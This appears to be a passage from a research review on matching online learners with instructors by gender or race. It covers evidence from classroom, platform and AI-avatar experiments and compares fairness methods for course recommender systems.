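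An experiment by Porter and Serra, cited by Eckrote-Nordland and colleagues, gives more direct evidence of role-model effects. Visits from female graduates led more women to take economics courses and major in economics. The visitors didn't teach or grade the students, so neither marking nor teaching style can explain the result. The visits also didn't require separating women from men. If role models are the main mechanism, a platform could get much of the benefit of matching by showing women instructors to everyone.

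But some of the apparent role-model effect may be due to teaching style. Carrell and colleagues found that some male professors taught women very effectively, even better than they taught men, and concluded that how a course is taught probably matters more to grades than having a role model. The professor's gender still mattered to the most able women's choice of degree after they accounted for this.

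There is good evidence that teachers' expectations differ by race. *Who Believes in Me?* (Gershenson, Holt and Papageorge, 2016) compared two teachers' expectations of the same student and found that non-Black teachers expected less of Black students than Black teachers did. It is harder to show how much of the benefit of a same-race teacher comes from this difference. Teachers can only form such expectations if they know the student, as a tutor does. A lecturer in a recorded video doesn't, so this mechanism can't apply to most of what a course recommender suggests.

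The evidence for stereotype threat is the weakest. Early laboratory experiments found that women did better on a maths test after hearing that it showed no gender differences. But in 2015 Flore and Wicherts combined the studies of schoolgirls and found signs of serious publication bias. In 2018 they and a colleague found no effect in a preregistered experiment with about 2,000 Dutch high school students. Even if the effect is real, it would support matching only if having a woman teacher reduced it, and none of the classroom studies described here tested that.

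### Single-sex schools

People who worry that matching will separate learners by gender sometimes point to single-sex schools. Pahlke, Hyde and Allison combined 184 studies, covering 1.6 million pupils in 21 countries, in *The Effects of Single-Sex Compared With Coeducational Schooling on Students' Performance and Attitudes* (2014). Single-sex schooling had modest advantages in studies that did not control for which pupils attend, but these mostly reflected differences between the pupils. In the better-controlled studies, the differences between school types were trivial and sometimes favoured mixed schools.

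However, in Seoul, where a lottery assigned pupils to high schools, Park, Behrman and Choi (2013) found that those at single-sex schools did better in college entrance exams and were more likely to go to a four-year college. Single-sex schools there may have differed from mixed ones in other ways, including their teachers.

Single-sex schooling changes a pupil's classmates, whereas matching changes the teacher. A girls' school can employ men, and a mixed school can assign a girl a female physics teacher. De Gendre and colleagues excluded single-sex schools and classes from their data because β₃ depends on comparing girls and boys with the same kinds of teacher. The lack of clear benefit from single-sex schooling, or of clear harm to test scores, is therefore not evidence about whether matching works or is safe.

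If a course platform mostly shows women courses taught by women and men courses taught by men, learners will also mostly meet their own gender in the discussion forums. The research on single-sex schools hardly applies to self-paced courses with no forum, because learners in them don't interact with classmates.

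## Does the presenter's gender matter in online courses and videos?

Online learners may see only an instructor's name in an email, a photograph on an enrolment page or a few minutes of video, while classroom students get to know a teacher over months. Even so, experiments on course platforms have found that women were more likely to enrol, and clicked more, when they saw a woman instructor. The evidence on whether they stay in the course is mixed, and small studies have found no benefit for learning.

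### Enrolling

Coursera ran the experiment that comes closest to what a recommender does. It emailed learners advertisements for a series of machine learning courses that were identical except that some emphasised a woman instructor and others a man. Sands, Hickey and Bakthavachalam explain in *How Online Education Is Increasing Gender Diversity in STEM* that the emails conveyed gender through first names and pronouns. Women who got the version with a woman instructor were 26% more likely to enrol in a STEM course. The instructor's gender made no difference to men.

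The 26% refers to enrolment in any STEM course on the platform, not just the advertised series. So the email may have made STEM in general more appealing to women, instead of only attracting them to one teacher.

Coursera did not publish how many people took part, what share of them enrolled, or a margin of error. Without the share who enrolled, we can't tell whether the 26% increase meant many extra enrolments or very few. If 1% of women enrolled after the email about a man, then 1.26% enrolled after the email about a woman, or one more for every 385 emails. If 10% enrolled, it is one more for every 38. A reliable test would need about 26,000 women per version in the first case and 2,300 in the second. Coursera has enough learners for either, so the result is believable, but outsiders can't check it. Coursera also didn't report whether the extra women finished their courses.

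Based on the experiment, Coursera has a reason to show women instructors to women, but no reason to show men instructors to men. Because men didn't react, the company could send everyone the email about a woman and gain just as many enrolments. EdSurge's *More Female Instructors Could Narrow the Gender Gap in STEM, Coursera Finds* (2017) reports that the company first planned changes for all learners, recruiting more women to teach STEM and using fewer gendered pronouns in course descriptions. By 2019, however, Coursera described a general policy of building personalised products when experiments show that "different users benefit notably from different experiences". That policy could lead to explicit matching by gender if the company counted an extra enrolment as a benefit.

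Enrolment records from a wider range of courses show a similar pattern. Kizilcec and Kambhampaty (2020), in *Identifying course characteristics associated with sociodemographic variation in enrollments*, examined 1.4 million enrolments in 159 courses from 20 institutions. Women made up 32% of enrolments in courses taught only by men, 41% in those taught by both men and women, and 50% in those taught only by women. The trend appeared in both STEM and non-STEM courses.

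These figures could mean that women instructors attract women or, as Kizilcec and Kambhampaty point out, that men avoid courses taught by women. For women's share to rise from 32% to 50%, either the number of women must more than double or the number of men must fall by more than half, and the percentages alone can't show which happened. Coursera's experiment favours the first explanation, since only women reacted to the emails. But subject could also explain part of the pattern, because the study separated courses only into STEM and non-STEM.

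Other features of the course page predicted women's enrolment nearly as well as the instructor's gender did. Women made up 45% of enrolments in courses without prerequisites and 29% in courses with them. Their share was 44% in courses with a workload of two and a half hours a week and 31% in courses with a workload of seven. If these links are even partly causal, a platform could attract more women by dropping unnecessary prerequisites, without considering any learner's gender.

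The instructors' skin colour did not predict how many people from developing countries enrolled. This is a weak test of race matching, because the researchers knew learners' countries but not their race, and they sorted courses only by whether most of their instructors looked white. A learner in Bangladesh and an instructor from Nigeria would count as a match.

A platform can also make a course more welcoming without changing the instructor. Kizilcec and Saltarelli tested this in *Psychologically Inclusive Design* (2019), using an online STEM course advertisement seen by 209,000 people. Adding a gender-inclusive photograph and statement raised the share of women who clicked by 26%. Similar changes to an enrolment page raised women's sign-ups by up to 18%, according to Women in Academia Report's *Adding Inclusive Message to Marketing Materials Can Increase Women’s Participation* (2019). The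 wording probably matters, because in another experiment, cited by Kizilcec and Kambhampaty, a more general statement about diversity attracted people with less education but did not attract more women.

### Clicking and posting

Christopher Brooks, Joshua Gardner and Kaifeng Chen tested whether seeing women in the videos changes what learners do after they enrol. University of Michigan School of Information's *How 'smart' online courses can help close the gender gap* (2018) describes their experiment in an introductory data science course on Coursera. The researchers divided 46,652 learners, of whom 9,683 were women, into two groups. One group saw a woman teach some of the lectures and the other saw a man teach them, with male lab assistants in the background in both versions.

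| Average per learner | Only men in the videos | A woman teaches some lectures |
|---|---|---|
| Women's clicks | 442 | 480 |
| Men's clicks | 508 | 496 |
| Forum posts by women who posted | 4.62 | 6.28 |
| Forum posts by men who posted | 6.31 | 5.67 |

Women clicked 8.5% more when a woman taught some of the lectures, and men clicked about 2.3% less. Women averaged 66 fewer clicks than men when only men appeared in the videos, and 16 fewer when there was a woman instructor. The university also describes the women's increase as a rise from 480 to 517 clicks, but only a rise from 442 to 480 fits the 8.5% figure.

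The forum figures are less reliable because they leave out everyone who never posted. A few frequent posters can shift the average a lot, and the videos may have changed who posted as well as how much they posted.

The videos had no effect on whether learners stayed in the course, so the extra clicks didn't lead more women to stay. The experiment also doesn't show that the clicks led anyone to learn more. A learner may click because she is curious or because she is replaying a passage she didn't understand.

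It is also unclear which women in the videos made the difference. The university's account says the researchers swapped men for women in some presentations and in the backgrounds of others, while Sands and colleagues mention only the people in the background. If the description of the two groups is right, the version women clicked on more was a mixed one, in which a woman taught some lectures and men stood behind her. That supports adding some women to the videos, but it doesn't show that women would respond better to seeing only women.

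Gardner nevertheless saw the results as a case for tailoring, and suggested that future courses could offer "many different videos for different audiences" instead of looking for the single best video. This was an early public argument for something close to explicit matching, and it has some force. If women respond to one version and men to another, a course that offers both doesn't have to put off either group. Gardner also hoped that tailoring would "empower all learners".

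Gardner's stated aim was to suit each individual, but the experiment measured group averages. Clicks could have risen by an average of 38 even if many women did not care who taught them and some preferred the man. Giving every woman the same version would therefore tailor the course to her gender rather than to her individual preferences. Letting learners choose between the two versions would be requested matching, and would avoid this problem.

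### Staying in the course

The best evidence on persistence comes from *Welcome to the Course* (Kizilcec, Saltarelli and colleagues, 2020), which found that a woman presenter seemed to discourage some women in an introductory programming course on edX. The researchers had expected her to encourage them.

The course had a female and a male instructor. The researchers recorded three versions of the welcome video with the same script, presented by both instructors, the man alone or the woman alone. They randomly assigned 39,796 learners to the three versions and counted how many attempted the first graded assignment. About half the learners had stated their gender, including roughly 3,800 women.

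Of the women who saw only the male instructor, 27.2% attempted the assignment, compared with 22.9% of those who saw only the female instructor. About 26% of women who saw both attempted it, which was not significantly different from the rate for the male instructor alone. Men's behaviour didn't change, whichever instructor they saw. Women's average grade was 12.6% with the man's video and 11.0% with the woman's, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

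The effect came almost entirely at the start. Women who reached the first assignment were about equally likely to attempt later ones, whichever video they had seen.

The drop was concentrated among women over 30. In that group, 18% attempted the assignment after seeing both instructors and 10% after seeing only the woman. Younger women showed no effect. The paper reports a 78% drop because it divides by the lower figure, but the usual calculation gives about 44%. There were only about 730 women over 30, or some 240 per version, so the difference amounts to roughly 20 people. The comparison was also unplanned, so it needs repeating before anyone designs a course around it.

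A more basic problem is that the experiment had only one female and one male presenter. It shows that some women responded less well to this particular woman than to this particular man, but the two also differed in other ways. She was 48 and he was 34, one had a French accent and the other a German one, and either could have been the better presenter. To separate the effect of gender from that of personality, the experiment would have needed several women and several men.

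Kizilcec and colleagues argue that age alone can't explain the result, citing a second experiment they ran at the same time in the next course of the series. In that experiment, 14,126 learners saw a welcome video presented either by the two professors or by two younger people labelled as students, again a woman and a man. Women were less likely to attempt the first assignment after seeing the students (17.7%) than after seeing the professors (22.3%), and men were again unaffected. The younger presenters therefore did worse here, whereas an older presenter did worse in the other experiment. This is only a partial answer, because the students differed from the professors in status and skin colour as well as age.

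The researchers suggest that women in a field where they face stereotypes may watch for signs of what is normal there, and may leave when something looks unusual. Older women may have more traditional ideas about who teaches programming. The researchers also suggest that selection may have played a part. The enrolment page looked notably technical, which may have put off the women who would have most liked to be welcomed by a woman, leaving those who already felt comfortable in a male-dominated field.

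The order of the videos may also explain the results. The woman presented the next two videos for everyone, so learners welcomed by the man soon saw both instructors, while learners welcomed by the woman saw her in three videos in a row. If they watched all three before the assignment, the experiment may have compared a mixed introduction with a single-gender one. That would fit the good result for the video with both instructors.

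Kizilcec and colleagues recommend that a man and a woman welcome students together. The evidence that this works better than a welcome from a man alone is weak, but it did no detectable harm, and platforms can do it without knowing anyone's gender. They also note that in an earlier experiment, men clicked less on a computer science advertisement when it addressed women in words, but not when it did so only with pictures.

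These results are compatible with the findings on enrolment. A woman's name in an email may persuade a woman to try machine learning, even if a different woman in a welcome video does nothing to keep her in the course. But the results conflict with the idea that a woman presenter is always the safer choice for women. At the Texas universities, having a woman instructor made little difference to whether women withdrew.

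### Learning

Psychologists have used short videos to test the *model-observer similarity hypothesis*. It holds that people learn more from a demonstrator who resembles them, because they pay closer attention and are more confident that they can do the same.

Schrader, Seufert and Zander (2021), in *Learning From Instructional Videos*, found no support for it. They showed 95 students at a German university a four-minute video about sexual maturity. The pictures and script were the same for everyone, but half the students heard a woman's voice and half a man's, and no speaker appeared on screen. The students took a 12-point test before and after the video. Their average gains were:

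| | Woman's voice | Man's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.38 | 4.74 |
| Men | 3.27 | 3.09 |

Women gained 0.36 points less from the woman's voice than from the man's, and men gained 0.18 points more. The same-gender effect, calculated the same way as β₃ in the classroom studies, is therefore −0.36 − 0.18 = −0.54 points. If anything, students did better with the other gender, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

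The sample was far too small to rule out a useful effect. Given how much the scores varied, the experiment could reliably detect a same-gender effect only if it was larger than about one SD, whereas effects in schools and universities are mostly below 0.1 SD. Results from a four-minute video about puberty are also weak evidence about programming courses, where stereotypes are different and learners spend weeks with the instructor.

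Schrader and colleagues cite three other laboratory studies, published by Hoogerheide and colleagues between 2016 and 2018, that used different material. None found that learning depended on whether the learner and the instructor had the same gender, either. In one, visible instructors demonstrated how to find faults in electrical circuits. Learners rated the men as more competent, but the instructor's gender had no effect on how much they learned or how much effort they reported.

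A few studies have found that everyone learns better from presenters of one gender, but the gender differs between studies. In one study that Schrader and colleagues cite, learners found a woman's voice more attractive and learned more mathematics from it. In another, learners thought men were more competent in subjects such as geology and learned more from them. Neither result supports matching learners with presenters by gender, since women and men would both do best with the same presenter.

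Schrader and colleagues report that people who can choose a presenter generally pick someone of their own gender, and that they trust such a presenter more and give them higher ratings. This pattern is likely to mislead a recommender, which would record a strong and consistent preference for presenters of the learner's own gender, even though these studies provide no evidence that following the preference helps anyone learn.

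### AI-generated presenters

Until recently, cost limited how far a platform could match presenters to learners. Kizilcec and colleagues gave the expense of studio time and technicians as one reason for changing only one video. Now a teacher can type a script and have software produce a video of a realistic-looking person reading it. To change the person's apparent gender, age or ethnicity, the teacher just generates the video again. Covering every combination of two genders, five ethnicities and three ages would take 30 versions of a lesson.

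Researchers have already discussed using AI-generated instructors for matching. *Video Lectures With AI-Generated Instructors* (Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan, 2024) cites a 2022 suggestion by Daniels and Lee that course developers could use AI to customise teachers by race, gender, age, voice, language and ethnicity. *The Personalization Paradox* (2026) tests virtual instructors that can match the user's personality and imitate the user's voice.

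Most experiments so far compare generated presenters with human ones. Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan had 100 students in Turkey watch two ten-minute lectures, with the same slides and script, from either a generated instructor or a human. Students who watched the human scored higher on engagement, about 59 against 47 on a scale from 15 to 105, with the largest gap in empathy. But the two groups did equally well on a ten-question test.

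Other studies agree that a generated presenter makes little difference to test results. In an experiment reported in *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026), 447 people learned equally well from management course videos with generated and human presenters, although they liked the human ones slightly more. In *Adult learners recall and recognition performance and affective feedback* (2024), neither recall nor learners' feelings about the presenter differed significantly. Engagement can also rise without a measurable gain in knowledge. In *AI-Generated Avatar Videos for Postoperative Patient Education Among Health Care Workers*, people who watched a generated presenter felt that they remembered more than people who read a handout, but they did not score significantly better on a knowledge test.

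Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026) varied the presenter's gender directly in a health education experiment, *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*. They asked 256 American adults to imagine they had just had a dental implant. Each person watched a realistic AI-generated woman or man explain how to look after it. Both avatars were white, looked about the same age and wore casual clothes, so this was a cleaner comparison of gender than two real instructors can provide.

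Women said they were more likely to follow the instructions when the avatar was a man (6.69 out of 7, against 6.37 for the woman). Men said they were slightly more likely to follow them when the avatar was a woman, but that difference wasn't significant. The difference between women's and men's reactions was only just statistically significant. The avatar's gender didn't affect either group's understanding, but 77% of people answered all five quiz questions correctly, so the quiz could hardly have detected a difference.

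Software that maximised stated willingness to follow dental advice would therefore show women a male presenter. Benadof and colleagues cite earlier findings that some women trust male health professionals more because of stereotypes, and warn that tailoring presenters by identity could reinforce such stereotypes. Likewise, if learners think men are more competent at electronics, a course platform that gave them the presenter they trusted most would keep showing them men, which could reinforce that belief.

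There is less evidence on ethnicity. Benadof and colleagues mention a pilot study in which a virtual assistant encouraged cancer screening. People were more willing to get screened when the assistant shared their race, but the researchers describe such findings as preliminary. The study measured intentions about health, not learning.

With human instructors, a platform can't give every woman a female programming teacher without overloading the few it has. Generated presenters would solve this problem, but no real woman would gain a student. A man could write the course, and the platform could put a woman's face on it for half the audience. It is doubtful whether this would have the effect of a role model, because a generated face, unlike a real woman who teaches programming, isn't evidence that women succeed in the field.

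Telling learners that the presenter is artificial may also weaken any benefit. In another experiment with 650 people by Benadof and colleagues, those who knew that a realistic avatar was AI-generated were less willing to return to the same dentist than those who saw a real person. They were not significantly less willing to follow the instructions.

The technology does make it easier to test whether matching works. A platform could change the presenter's apparent gender while keeping the script, age, accent and clothing the same, assign the versions at random and give everyone the same test. Detecting a same-gender effect of 0.05 SD would take about 50,000 learners who finished the test, half of them women. A large platform could reach that many, though a laboratory could not. It would be wise to use several faces of each gender in case learners dislike one of them.

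### What software trained on clicks would do

A platform could skip that trial and let its software show each learner whichever version gets the most clicks. The averages from the data science course give an idea of what would happen. Women were 21% of the learners in that experiment, so the average for all learners depends mostly on men.

| Videos shown | Clicks per woman | Clicks per man | Clicks per learner |
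|---|---|---|---|
| Only men, for everyone | 442 | 508 | 494 |
| A woman teaches some lectures, for everyone | 480 | 496 | 493 |
| A woman for women, only men for men | 480 | 508 | 502 |

Matching gets 1.6% more clicks than the next best choice. If the software had to choose one version for everyone, it would pick the one with only men because men outnumbered women nearly four to one, even though women reacted about three times as strongly. The difference between 494 and 493 is far too small to be meaningful, but a program that picks the highest average would still act on it.

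The choice of presenter would depend on which measure the software was built to maximise. If it maximised enrolments, it would show women a woman, based on Coursera's email experiment. The experiment found no real difference among men, so what they saw would depend on chance. If the software maximised attempts at the first assignment, it would not welcome women with the woman instructor alone, at least in the programming course on edX. A platform that used both measures could attract a woman to a course with one presenter and then greet her with another, and its engineers might regard both decisions as successful personalisation.

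In a recommender system, the measures most likely to be mistaken for learning are enrolments, clicks, forum posts and ratings. Platforms can record these within days for every learner, but all of them can vary with who the presenter is. Test scores are scarcer, and in these studies they barely varied with the presenter. Present evidence therefore gives no reason to include gender in a system that ranks presenters by what learners can do afterwards.

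## Can unwanted patterns be removed, and do learners accept the result?

Engineers can make recommendations depend less on gender, often with a small measured loss of accuracy. A recommender still picks up gender from behaviour when gender is left out of the inputs, so engineers have to correct for it. They can change the records before training, change what the model optimises or the vectors it learns during training, or reorder the recommended lists after training.

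A recommender system may give women instructors less exposure than their share of the courses, or it may show female and male learners different instructors or subjects. Correcting the first problem doesn't necessarily correct the second, and can make the second worse.

### Changing the records before training

*Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and Marras, 2020) examined the under-exposure of women instructors, using a version of the COCO data with about 600,000 ratings of 10,000 online courses. Women accounted for about 17% of the catalogue but only 12% of the five-star ratings, which the study treated as signs of interest. A form of matrix factorisation trained on those ratings gave women about 10% of the exposure in lists of ten recommended courses.

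One remedy is upsampling, or repeating some of the records. Suppose women teach 17% of the courses on a platform, but their courses have only 120 of its 1,000 ratings. Adding 60 copies of such ratings raises women's share to 180 of 1,060, or 17%. To make each copy, the software picks a course, favouring those with more women among the instructors, and duplicates one of its real ratings. The model is then trained on more examples of people liking women's courses, so it learns to score those courses higher.

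Raising women's share of the records to match their share of the catalogue may not raise their exposure to the same level. In film data that Boratto and colleagues used for comparison, women directors had 6.0% of the catalogue and 2.8% of the exposure. Raising their share of the records to 6.0% raised their exposure to 5.2%. The researchers therefore tried different amounts of copying. They also tried inventing ratings by pairing women's courses with random learners, but on the course data this closed less of the gap than copying did, and it lowered accuracy.

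Copying real ratings to improve women instructors' exposure may also increase matching by gender, which the study did not measure. The copies come from learners who already chose women instructors. If most of those learners are women, the copies strengthen the link between women learners and women instructors.

### Changing the model during training

Engineers can also add a fairness penalty to the quantity that training optimises. Boratto and colleagues had the model maximise

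(1 − λ) × (accuracy) − λ × (women's share of predicted scores − women's share of the catalogue)²

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the penalty. If women's courses receive 10% of the predicted scores and make up 17% of the catalogue, the squared term is 0.07², or 0.0049. At 16% it is only 0.0001. The model can therefore lower the penalty by scoring women's courses higher, but only as long as the gain outweighs any loss of accuracy.

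The table shows the results on the course data. NDCG, a standard accuracy score, is higher when courses the learner later liked appear near the top of the list. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Correction | Gap between women's catalogue share and exposure | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 points | 0.0153 |
| Copied ratings | 0.2 points | 0.0157 |
| Penalty | 6.6 points | 0.0182 |
| Copied ratings and penalty | 0.9 points | 0.0178 |

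Nearly all of the effect came from copying. The penalty had little effect on its own because the records contained too few ratings of women's courses for it to act on. None of these corrections reduced accuracy, but that is only mildly reassuring, because every version scored below 0.02 and predicted learners' preferences too poorly to have much accuracy to lose.

*Adversarial training* works on the learners' vectors instead. A second model, the adversary, tries to guess each learner's gender from the vector, and the recommender trains to minimise

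(its own prediction error) − λ × (the adversary's error)

Adversarial training favors vectors that predict choices well but from which a second model, the adversary, cannot reliably infer gender. Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025), in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, cite a job recommender by Rus and colleagues that uses this method. However, a stronger adversary may still be able to infer gender from vectors that defeated a weaker one.

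A simpler method is to find the direction in the vectors that separates women from men, and remove it. Let b be the average vector for women minus the average for men, scaled to length 1. Each learner's vector u then becomes

u* = u − (u · b) b

In the matrix factorisation example, Maria and Tom have the vectors (0.9, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.4). If these are also the averages for women and men, the difference is (0, 0.8), so b is (0, 1). Removing the part along b leaves both learners with (0.9, 0). Maria's scores for the woman's and the man's programming courses were 0.84 and 0.60. Now both courses score 0.72 for both learners, so gender no longer affects whose course comes first.

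This *projection* removes everything along b, whatever its source. If Maria's second number also reflected a liking for short exercises, which happened to be more common among women, the projection removes that too.

Krause and colleagues tested projection on choices among 100 German adult education courses. Before the correction, a course's average rank differed by 3.8 places between women and men. Projection cut this to 2.2 places, and their own method, *gender deconfounding*, cut it to 1.4. Accuracy barely changed, with an NDCG of 0.72 or 0.73 throughout.

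Gender deconfounding gives each course two extra numbers during training, one for its appeal to women as a group and one for its appeal to men. For example, women chose a vegan cooking course 38% of the times they saw it, and men 9%. The extra numbers capture that difference, and the software drops them when it makes recommendations. Using gender in training this way can reduce its influence on the recommendations, but gender bias increased when the researchers left the numbers in.

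### Re-ranking a list by hand

Re-ranking changes the order of a model's results without changing the model. Boratto, Gómez, Salamó and others developed a two-pass method for teachers grouped by continent, and it works the same way for gender. The first pass gives each group its target share of places on the lists (its *visibility*). The second moves courses up or down the lists until each group also has its target exposure.

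Suppose a platform scores ten programming courses for a learner and shows the top five. Women teach four of the ten, so the target is 40%.

| Course | Instructor | Score | Original place | After first pass | After second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Man | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Man | 0.88 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | Man | 0.85 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | Woman | 0.80 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | Man | 0.78 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
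| F | Woman | 0.76 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| G | Man | 0.75 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| H | Woman | 0.70 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| I | Man | 0.66 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| J | Woman | 0.60 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Women start with one place in five. The first pass swaps the lowest-ranked man on the list, E, with the highest-ranked woman outside it, F. The list loses 0.78 − 0.76 = 0.02 in predicted score, and women now have two places. These are the bottom two, so with logarithmic weights women's share of the exposure rises only from 15% to 28%. The second pass swaps B with D and C with F, which raises the share to 38%. No arrangement of five courses gives exactly 40%, so the method applies the 40% target to all lists together. If we weight each score by its place, this list has lost 1.3% of its predicted value.

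Boratto's data covered 12,472 courses and nearly 300,000 learners. North American teachers gave 53% of the courses and received 58% of the ratings. In a plain best-seller list, they held 72% of the places, and teachers from Africa and South America held none. Re-ranking reduced the gaps in visibility and exposure to almost zero for every continent. The NDCG of the most accurate algorithm fell from 0.2068 to 0.2008 (3%) when each continent's target was its share of ratings, and to 0.1952 (6%) when the target was its share of courses. Boratto calls the losses negligible, which slightly understates them, since other algorithms lost up to 10%.

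The test may overstate that loss because it counts a course as relevant only if the learner rated it. Recommending a good course from Kenya that the platform had never shown her therefore usually counts as a mistake.

Asian teachers gave 10.4% of the courses but received 5.3% of the ratings, so a target based on courses gives them about twice as much exposure as one based on ratings. A target based on ratings reflects what learners chose, but earlier rankings influenced those choices. Using courses instead avoids this problem but rewards a group for uploading courses that few people want.

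Exposure can also conflict with relevance. Boratto found that learners in Spain who took courses in Spanish mostly took courses from Spain, while South Americans mostly took South American ones. Raising South America's share of recommendations could fill some learners' lists with courses they can't follow or don't want, unless the software swaps in only suitable ones.

Continents are also a crude grouping. Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *The Winner Takes it All* that recommenders gave courses from the United States a larger share of exposure than their already large share of the data. A target for North America does not stop American courses from crowding out Canadian or Mexican ones. Targets for individual countries would be hard to meet, because 20 of the 74 countries supply about 90% of the courses.

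### How fair exposure can increase matching

Boratto's method collects the possible swaps from all learners' lists and makes those with the smallest loss first. This keeps the total loss low, but a platform that used the method for gender could end up matching learners with instructors by gender, which it wanted to avoid.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men each see ten courses, and women teach 20% of the courses on both groups' lists. The platform wants 30% overall, so women instructors need 200 more of the 2,000 places. If women learners like woman-taught courses slightly more than men do, each swap might lower the relevance score by 0.01 on a woman's list and 0.03 on a man's. The software then makes all 200 swaps on women's lists. Women instructors reach the 30% target, but they now teach 40% of the courses that women see and still only 20% of those that men see. The gap between the two groups,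 w − m, has grown from zero to 20 percentage points.

A platform can prevent this by applying the target to each list separately. Women and men would then see about the same mix of instructors, and the software wouldn't need to know any learner's gender. This loses more predicted clicks, because it replaces some swaps that lose few clicks with swaps that lose more.

### Fairness between students

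Other researchers have tried to equalise what learners receive. Polyzou, Kalantzi and Karypis (2021), in *FaiREO*, treat a recommendation as an opportunity to consider a course that the student might otherwise have overlooked. By default, their rule for each course is

(students in the group who are shown it) / (all students who are shown it) = (the group's share of all students)

If 30 of a department's 100 students are women and the software suggests a programming course to 50 people, 15 of them should be women. Polyzou and colleagues call this equality of opportunity, but it is closer to demographic parity because it applies whether or not the students are interested. A department can also set different shares.

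Their software starts with the five highest-scoring courses for each student. It then replaces one course on one student's list at a time, choosing the replacement that most reduces

V = a × (unfair recommendations) + (1 − a) × (quality lost)

where each term is the percentage for the worst-affected group and a sets the balance between them. It stops when no single replacement lowers V. One version then accepts a limited number of replacements that raise V, in case they lead to a better solution.

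Polyzou and colleagues tested this on three semesters of data from computer science students at the University of Minnesota, 112 to 188 per semester. At first, 15% to 22% of the worst-affected group's recommendations were unfair by their rule. The software reduced this to 2% or less and lowered quality by less than 10%. But they measured quality as the sum of the recommender's own scores, so if those scores underestimate women's interest in programming, correcting the error counts as a loss.

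The university's data did not include gender or race. The researchers instead grouped students by how they entered the university and how many credits they transferred, as a rough guide to their social and economic background. Students who arrive with many credits may well need different courses from those with few, so showing each course to both groups at the same rate isn't obviously fair.

Marras and colleagues avoid demographic groups altogether. They measure seven properties of each learner's list: how familiar the subjects are, how recently the courses were updated, the mix of levels and of formats, ratings, class size and price. The platform sets a target for each property, and the software picks the list that maximises

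(1 − λ) × (predicted interest) + λ × (closeness to the targets)

On COCO data from 43,021 learners, this made lists meet the targets more closely and more equally across learners. As λ rose, accuracy stayed about the same for most of the algorithms but fell noticeably for two. In one example, the average price of the ten recommended courses fell by about 60%, and two of the courses were free. The list also covered a narrower range of subjects, because familiarity was one of the targets.

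A platform could use this method without asking anyone's gender. But the method would not prevent matching by gender, because a woman and a man could receive lists of equally cheap, recent and well-rated courses taught by completely different instructors. The platform could add the share of women instructors as an eighth property and set the same target for every learner's list. Neither Marras and colleagues' study nor the other studies of exposure and opportunity described here tested their lists with live learners.

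### Do learners prefer the biased list?

Krause and colleagues set out to check an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which about 200 American college students rated suggested majors. On average, the students preferred the biased recommender to the debiased one.

According to Krause and colleagues, the original experiment had several flaws. The biased recommender learned only from people of the student's own gender. The debiased one learned from both genders, so it apparently had about two thirds more data. Wang and colleagues had also removed a term for each major's general popularity from the debiased version only, so students may have disliked losing popular majors rather than gendered ones. The debiasing method, projection, was also the weakest of the three that Krause and colleagues tried on their own data.

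Their replication used the German adult education courses and the gender deconfounding method. Participants made ten choices between sets of four courses, then rated five recommended courses they hadn't yet seen. Half got biased recommendations and half got debiased ones. Half of each group first read a short text about how AI systems reproduce gender stereotypes, with an assurance that this system did not. The assurance was false for those who got biased recommendations, which let the researchers separate the effect of the text from that of the recommendations. They analysed 762 of 801 responses, from 378 women and 384 men.

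Women rated the biased recommendations significantly higher, both for satisfaction with the courses and for the quality of the recommendations. Men slightly preferred the debiased ones, but the difference was not significant. The published test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.4 SD among women and almost none among men. The text about stereotypes, which was only a few sentences long, had no significant effect. The idea that an explanation would help came from a 20-person questionnaire in the earlier study.

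The difference between women and men may be due more to women's majority in the training data than to gender. Women made up 74% of the people whose choices trained the model, so it had far more data on typically female tastes. If so, the result could reverse on a programming platform where most learners are men, with men preferring the biased recommendations and women not minding the debiased ones. Krause and colleagues suggest testing this with balanced data.

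One could reasonably treat these ratings as an argument against debiasing. A recommender is supposed to find courses that a learner wants, and she usually knows what she wants better than its designers do. Projection discounts part of her record. If a woman has chosen yoga three times, projection treats part of that preference as an effect of her gender, and the recommender shows her less yoga because other women like it too. The German courses weren't aimed at particular jobs, and it is hard to see whom an extra yoga class would harm.

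Supporters of debiasing can reply that stereotypes and earlier recommendations helped to form these tastes. A learner who prefers a familiar list can still benefit from an unexpected course on a different one. In both studies, acceptance of the debiased recommendations was related to how participants felt about careers dominated by the other gender, which fits the idea that the preference comes partly from beliefs about where women and men belong. But a woman who avoids a mostly male profession may have a realistic idea of what working there is like, and different recommendations won't change those conditions.

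Ratings given a few minutes after reading some course titles can't settle this. A better experiment would give each learner one kind of list for several months, then compare what the groups enrolled in, what they finished and whether they were glad they took the courses. Until someone runs it, the ratings are a good reason to be careful about removing gender-typical interests from a learner's profile. They have little bearing on fairer exposure for instructors, because the participants were judging courses, not instructors.

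### Missing labels and conflicting aims

Most of these corrections require data on who belongs to which group. Marras and colleagues note that people who build educational software often don't have this information. Boratto and colleagues had to infer instructors' gender from their names using a commercial service, and kept only the guesses the service rated more than 75% certain. That probably excludes people with rare or unisex names more often than others.

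Wrong labels are most harmful when the group is small. Suppose women are 17% of instructors and the software mislabels 10% of women and 10% of men. It will label about 24% of instructors as women, but only 65% of those will be women. If a platform then promotes everyone with that label equally, more than a third of the instructors it promotes will be men.

The labels are also nearly always binary. Boratto and colleagues considered only women and men because their data had no other categories, and Krause and colleagues excluded participants who gave any other answer. A platform could ask people to describe themselves and let them decline. This is easier to do with instructors, because there are far fewer of them than learners and they often have public profiles. That is another advantage of setting a target for each list, which requires only the instructors' gender.

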